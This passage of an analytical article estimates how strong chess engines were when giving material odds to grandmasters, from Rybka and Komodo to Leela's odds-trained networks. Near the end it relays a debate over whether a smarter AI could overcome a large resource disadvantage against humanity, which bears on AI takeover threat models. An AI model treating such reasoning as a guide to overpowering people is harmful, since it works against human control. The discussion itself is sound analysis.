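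These values produce very different ratings for the same engine. Against Movsesian, weighting 650 and 500 by the number of games gives an average handicap of 600, and a performance rating of 2658 + 600 + 191 = 3449. Kaufman also estimated about 3450, though he was unsure of the handicap values and whether to use Movsesian's standard or rapid rating. Against Neuman, the 700 points that Laskos found for c2 and f2 give only 2464 + 700 − 241 = 2923. The matches were five weeks apart, and a gap of more than 500 points is too large to be luck, even in matches this short, so at least one of the handicap values must be badly wrong for games against people.

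### Nakamura's match as a rating

The same uncertainty affects the Nakamura match. The low values below use Gersenson's table and Kaufman's rule, which gives 225 for the f2 pawn. The high values use 730 for pawn and move and raise the f2 pawn's value in proportion. Nobody had measured the four-move handicap, so its value here is about halfway between the f2 pawn and the smaller of the other two handicaps, following Kaufman's ranking.

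| Handicap | Low value | High value |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn and move | 450 | 730 |
| f2 pawn | 225 | 365 |
| Exchange | 500 | 500 |
| Four moves | 340 | 430 |
| Average | 379 | 506 |

Komodo's 62.5% score corresponds to a lead of 89 points. Its performance was therefore 2787 + 379 + 89 = 3255 with the low handicap values and 2787 + 506 + 89 = 3382 with the high ones. The 127-point difference comes entirely from the handicap values. If Nakamura had taken the pawn on move 14 of game 3 and won, the lead would have been zero and both estimates would have been 89 points lower. An estimate from a four-game match also has a standard deviation of about 140 points.

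### Rybka in 2008 and Komodo in 2015

Comparing two matches played at the same handicaps depends less on these values, because they largely cancel out. The closest pair is Milov's match with Rybka, excluding the two games without a material handicap, and Movsesian's match with Komodo.

| | Rybka v Milov | Komodo v Movsesian |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn and move | 0.5 out of 2 | 3 out of 4 |
| Exchange | 1.5 out of 4 | 1.5 out of 2 |
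| Total | 2 out of 6 | 4.5 out of 6 |
| Implied lead | −120 | +191 |
| Opponent's rating | 2705 | 2658 |
| Time limit | 90+30 | 45+15 |
| Processor cores | 8 | 24 |

Komodo did 311 points better, but its opponent was rated 47 points lower, so the implied gain is about 264 points in seven years. With six games in each match, the standard deviation of that estimate is around 160 points. The 95% range runs roughly from a loss of 60 points to a gain of 590, so these games alone do not establish that Komodo was stronger.

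Some of the gain also came from the conditions. Kaufman later estimated the difference between slow games and 15+10 at 136 points for an old Rybka. If "slow" means 90+30 and each halving of the time has the same effect, the faster limit gave Komodo about 60 points. The new castling rule made exchange odds easier to give. The larger computer made Komodo stronger without any improvement in the program, except when Gersenson's notebook had to be used instead.

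The mix of handicaps could raise or lower the estimate. Komodo played more of its games at pawn and move, so the estimated gain rises by about 75 points if that handicap is worth 730 points and the exchange 500, but falls by about 15 if pawn and move is worth only 450. Using Movsesian's rapid rating would add 65 points. A real gain of 200 to 300 points is plausible, but the match results aren't enough to narrow that range.

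### Did the grandmasters prepare?

Blass, writing after Nakamura's match, thought the prize money was too small for the match to show what a top player could do. He expected a person to do better if offered $600,000 for a win and given six months to prepare. Grandmasters normally rely on many memorised opening moves, which are useless when a pawn is missing. Komodo is much less affected, because it can usually find good opening moves by calculation. Blass also doubted that a rating carries over to handicap games, since some players may be better at reaching winning positions than at winning them.

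Another poster replied that the handicap already gives the human a significant advantage in the opening, and that beating Komodo would still be extremely difficult even with plenty of preparation and a million-dollar prize for each win. Laskos agreed that preparation matters more when the f7 pawn is missing, but did not think it would decide the result.

The human players' preparation was uneven. Mikhalevski admitted to "almost none", and Neuman had no warning of his pawn-and-move game. Kaufman, by contrast, told thekingman in the same thread that he had analysed the f7 handicap at length before the Movsesian match. He considered it much easier to prepare for than the exchange. Milov, who had prepared, scored 1.5 out of 2 against Rybka at pawn and move.

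Blass's objection is therefore strong for pawn and move, where a prepared grandmaster would probably have done better than these scores. It is weaker for the exchange games. In game 3, Nakamura increased his advantage in the opening, then lost it through middlegame decisions that no memorised opening would have covered. Some of the apparent lack of preparation may also have been deliberate. When Kaufman said that Movsesian had wasted his opening advantage at pawn and move, Movsesian answered that he was trying to reach the kind of position he wanted against a machine.

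Erenburg's match in June 2016 avoided the problem of unfamiliar positions, because all the pieces were on the board and he could use the openings he knew. He had White in every game and 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while Komodo ran on a laptop with 3 minutes plus 1 second per move. He lost 3.5–0.5. In the last game he made a mistake on move 39 in a position that had looked almost certain to be a draw, according to *Komodo Beats Erenburg In Time Odds Match*.

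Laskos, quoted by Ozymandias (2016) in *Next Komodo vs. GM handicap match*, calculated from this result that the restricted Komodo had played at a rating slightly above 2900. He estimated that its full time and 24 cores would add another 400 points, putting the unrestricted engine slightly above 3300, but he preferred a figure of 3250 because it was based on more games. Erenburg, who had an even score against Carlsen over four games, thought Carlsen would be very unlikely to win a game under the same conditions but might draw most of them.

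## Why can engines now give a knight or a rook?

After 2016, Komodo's handicaps kept growing until it began to lose. In 2018 it played Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, a leading French grandmaster, at different odds in each game. Komodo won at two pawns, at pawn and two moves, and even when it gave a knight in return for the f7 pawn. It lost when the odds included the exchange.

In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon played six rapid games against an engine that started without a knight, and won 5–1. According to Smerdon's *Knight Slays Dragon*, three-quarters of the people surveyed beforehand had predicted an easy win for the engine. He had not played a serious game since 2017, and he lost the first game after blundering away his extra piece in the opening. After that he exchanged pieces whenever he could, even if it meant giving up material. In game 2 he gave up one pawn to exchange queens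 and another to exchange a pair of rooks.

On the second day Smerdon chose the Stonewall Dutch three times. In this opening Black blocks the centre with pawns on d5, e6 and f5. Few lines open up, so there are few tactics for an engine to find, and knights gain value relative to bishops. Komodo could not prevent the exchanges that followed, and he won all three games, two of them after more than 80 moves.

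Smerdon estimated that Komodo was 900 rating points stronger than he was. Komodo's 5–1 defeat corresponds to a deficit of 280 points, so the knight was worth about 1,180 points in this match, close to the 1,100 in Gersenson's table. Anthony Wirig beat Komodo at knight odds in 2021, and Ben Finegold and Eugene Perelshteyn did so in 2022.

### Why the best move is often the wrong one

The Rybka and Komodo matches had already shown that ordinary engines choose moves as if the opponent will reply perfectly. When such an engine starts a knight down, the move it rates highest may just be the one that loses most slowly.

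Suppose the engine can either exchange queens or keep them. Exchanging them leaves it three pawns behind in a simple position that a grandmaster nearly always wins. Keeping them loses another pawn, but the grandmaster must then find three accurate moves in a row. If he has an 80% chance of finding each one, he finds all three only 51% of the time (0.8³). Keeping the queens is much better against him, but an ordinary engine exchanges them because it chooses its moves as if he will always find the best reply.

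Replying to Kaufman (2024) in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, Blass posted a real position in which Black can either give up a rook or move the king and allow a forced checkmate that the opponent may overlook. Komodo gave up the rook, which leaves no practical chance against a grandmaster. Blass thought the king move offered a small chance.

The same indifference to human error appears in drawn positions. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a position in which AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, chose a move that led straight to a draw. Other moves also drew without risk and would have given the opponent chances to go wrong. AlphaZero treats all moves that keep the balance as equal, so it did not favor them.

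*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares this with rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses at random cannot be exploited, but gains no advantage over someone who always plays rock. Playing paper beats that opponent, at the risk that they switch to scissors. An engine that starts a piece down has little to lose by taking such risks.

### Contempt, and then networks trained for odds

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an engine built on the same approach as AlphaZero, with a neural network that learned by playing against itself. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) explains that since 2019 the network has estimated the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately. An engine needs these separate estimates to distinguish a guaranteed draw from a position that each side wins half the time. Both have an expected score of 50%, but the second is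 far more promising against a weaker opponent.

Version 0.30 of Leela used its win, draw and loss estimates for a new kind of contempt. Rybka's contempt in 2008 made draws less attractive by a fixed amount. With Leela, the user enters how much weaker the opponent is, for example 400 rating points, and the engine sharpens its play to match, according to Sadler in *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*.

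In November 2023 the Leela team put LeelaKnightOdds, a program that starts each game without one of its knights, on the chess site Lichess. About three months later, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated that the program was performing at a FIDE rating of 2630 in rapid games and 2700 in blitz. In games with one minute per player plus one second per move, it had won 178 and drawn two.

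The Czech grandmaster David Navara still beat this version 7–3 on 30 March 2024. Sadler (2024) reports in *GM David Navara* that he had played through more than 250 of its games by hand and drawn up five rules for himself, including exchanging queens when possible, keeping the position quiet and watching the clock. He won the first two games easily at 5+3, then chose faster time limits to make the match closer. Both his losses came at the faster limits, and in one he ran out of time.

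Contempt could not make up for the network's lack of training on games that started with missing pieces. Its training games had started with all the pieces on the board, and the network played worse the more pieces the team removed. Missing bishops caused the most trouble. The network played as if the bishop were still there and neglected the resulting pawn weaknesses, according to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024).

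By the end of 2024, Leela was using networks trained for odds games. A reply to *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a collection of results from Lichess, says that these networks trained against Maia, a family of networks that imitate human moves. Leela's networks could therefore learn which positions people misplay.

According to the same reply, searching more than about 1,000 positions per move made the engine play worse, because it found the refutations of its own best tricks. The team therefore kept the search short, and later extended contempt to the search. By late 2025 the programs searched further once a position was no longer objectively lost, when ordinary good moves become useful again.

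### The results, by time limit

The table gives Leela's score first. Leela moves within a second or two at every limit, so extra time helps only the human.

| Date | Opponent | Handicap | Time limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | knight | 5+3 to 3+1 | 3–7 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | knight | 10+5 at first, mostly 3+2 | 9.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | knight | 60+30 | 3.5–4.5 |
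| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | knight | 3+2 | 8.5–0.5 |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | knight | 3+2 | 14–2 |
| June 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | rook | 3+2 | 9.5–4.5 |
| July 2025 | Jaan Ehlvest | queen | 3+0 | 3–1 |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | rook | 90+30 | 22–9 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | queen for knight | 3+1 | 14–20 |

Navara and Liang are unusually easy to compare because their FIDE ratings were 2688 and 2687. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives their results at 3+2 separately. Navara scored 4.5 out of 6 against the contempt version, and Liang scored 2 out of 10 against the odds-trained network. Leela therefore performed 191 rating points below Navara and 241 above Liang, a gain of 432 points in under nine months. The standard deviation of that estimate is about 165 points, so some improvement is very likely, though its size is uncertain.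 Faster hardware does not explain the gain, because Navara had faced a machine with four high-end graphics cards.

Liang's other four games began at 10+5, and he won one and drew three. He was ahead until the clock sped up.

The best players in the world did no better than Liang at 3+2. Caruana, then second on the FIDE list, drew one of his nine games and lost the rest. Nakamura won his first game, drew two and lost thirteen. That was better than other members of the world's top 50, who had scored 4% in 80 games without a win, according to Kaufman (2025) in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*. Kaufman guessed that Nakamura would be evenly matched at knight odds with a 10+5 time limit, or at rook odds with 3+2. But Nakamura lost the match at rook odds too, although he had White in eight of the fourteen games.

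Benjamin beat Leela with an hour plus 30 seconds a move. He won the first two games, lost one and drew five. After the first day, the team raised Leela's search limit from 20,000 to 30,000 positions per move. Leela did not lose any of the remaining five games, but with so few games that may have been chance. Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, quotes Kaufman, who called the draw in the last game a miracle because Leela had reached a losing endgame.

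### How much of this is the clock?

More time raises the chance that a person finds each difficult move. If the 80% in the earlier example becomes 95%, the chance of finding all three rises from 51% to 86%, and the trick loses most of its value.

The largest classical test took place in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025, with prize money for wins and draws. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports 31 games at rook odds against players with an average rating of 2166. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, a performance rating of 2321, while playing up to twelve games at once. Every player who beat it had a Lichess accuracy score of at least 97%, and some players lost with scores above 90%. Leela typically reduced its disadvantage gradually until one serious mistake by its opponent made the game close.

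The same article compares this result with blitz games at rook odds against grandmasters in the world's top 50. Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9, for a performance rating of 2909. The two ratings differ by 588 points, which the article rounds to 600. It puts the usual gap between the quality of blitz and classical play at about 500 points, and concludes that odds widen it.

That conclusion is shaky, because the two groups of opponents differed by almost 550 rating points. Leela's performance rating in Jerusalem rose with the strength of the opposition, reaching 2417 against the titled players. According to the article, this is because Leela plays as if its opponent were strong enough to score 50%, so it allows early draws by repetition that weaker players accept. Using 2417 instead of 2321 cuts the gap to 492 points, the usual figure. Many of the Jerusalem players were also young and probably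 underrated, which would narrow the gap further.

There are also reasons to discount the online blitz figures. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people may stop or take a smaller handicap once they start winning, and that they may play worse than usual because they copy Leela's speed. Commenters added that people resign unrated games too readily. Whittington (2026) argued in *Queen for Knight challenge* that blitz proves nothing because simple oversights decide it. Kaufman agreed that a performance at 3+1 would fall by several hundred points at long time limits. He also put a strong grandmaster at 3+1 roughly level with a 2200 player at 30+10, so a blitz match against a grandmaster tests something closer to master-level chess.

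To give players a reason to try, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to beat Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games at queen-for-knight odds. With three minutes per player and no added time, Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so he allowed an extra second per move. Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating was above 2700, then won the prize after a losing first day. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) put Leela's FIDE blitz performance at about 2580 with the extra second, and more than 100 points higher without it. A second challenge, in which Leela gives two knights with three minutes per player and no added time, opened on 21 March 2026.

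### Two grandmasters who faced both generations

Ehlvest and Benjamin both received a pawn from Rybka in 2007 and lost fairly narrowly. In 2025, Ehlvest's opponent gave him a queen. He was 63 by then, still rated 2532, and had three minutes per game, compared with 45 in 2007. In a post quoted in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Restrepo, 2025), Kaufman adds that Ehlvest moved faster than he needed to and blamed his loss mainly on that.

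Faster time controls alone cannot explain a jump from pawn odds to queen odds. Kaufman estimates that a three-minute game calls for about twice the handicap of a slow one, which would raise a pawn to roughly two pawns, while a queen is worth about eight. Age explains some of the remaining difference, and luck could have had much to do with the result over only four games.

Benjamin's case is better evidence because the conditions match. He played eight games at 60+30 both times, losing 4.5–3.5 with an extra pawn and winning 4.5–3.5 with an extra knight. His rating had fallen from about 2600 to 2473 in between. The values from the Komodo years put a pawn at 225 to 450 points, depending on which pawn and who moves first, and a knight at 1,100. The conversion formula then gives

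2007: 2600 + (225 to 450) + 44 = 2869 to 3094

2025: 2473 + 1100 − 44 = 3529

The engines' results at odds improved by roughly 450 to 650 points against the same opponent. Because there were few games, this estimate has a standard deviation of about 140 points. Part of the improvement comes from ordinary progress in engines over seventeen years, and part from skill at giving odds.

### Playing for mistakes

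Strength in ordinary chess helps an engine little at large odds. *When do brains beat brawn in chess* describes ten games that its amateur author played with an extra queen against Stockfish. The amateur lost only one, by avoiding large blunders and exchanging pieces. Leela's queen-odds program wins blitz games against grandmasters at the same handicap. Stockfish is one of the strongest engines, so the difference must come almost entirely from how the two programs play when far behind.

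That post became part of an argument about AI. Its author concluded that a more intelligent AI would not necessarily overcome a large disadvantage in resources against humanity, just as Stockfish could not overcome a missing queen. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) likewise stressed that AlphaZero was superhuman only when both sides started equal. The main objection is that Stockfish was not designed to beat weaker players from a lost position, and an engine later trained to do so did far better. Critics also point out that chess differs from real conflicts in too many ways for any particular handicap to carry over.

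Ansari thought that Leela's tricks would probably fail against other engines. Kaufman disagreed in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). He argued that the side that is behind should avoid even exchanges against any opponent, since being outnumbered 9 to 8 is better than 5 to 4. In his team's tests, the odds programs did much better than normal engines against programs trained on human games. They also did better against traditional engines, though probably by less. Some of the improvement therefore comes from better play in positions with missing pieces, and the rest comes from playing for human error.

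Both kinds of skill were largely missing from the earlier matches, so the results must have understated what an engine of the same strength could do at odds. As a small example, Komodo's knight-for-bishop exchange in its first game with Nakamura made it easy for him to draw. The effect was probably modest at pawn odds, where the position is close to normal and good ordinary moves still work, and large at odds of a knight or more.

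Training an engine for odds also changes what a handicap value means. Leela gained about 430 points at knight odds between Navara's match and Liang's because its makers trained it for odds, and it made no comparable jump in ordinary chess. In the conversion formula, the engine's strength stays nearly the same while its score rises, so the value of the knight must fall by most of those 430 points. A handicap value measured with Komodo or Rybka therefore cannot simply be applied to Leela.
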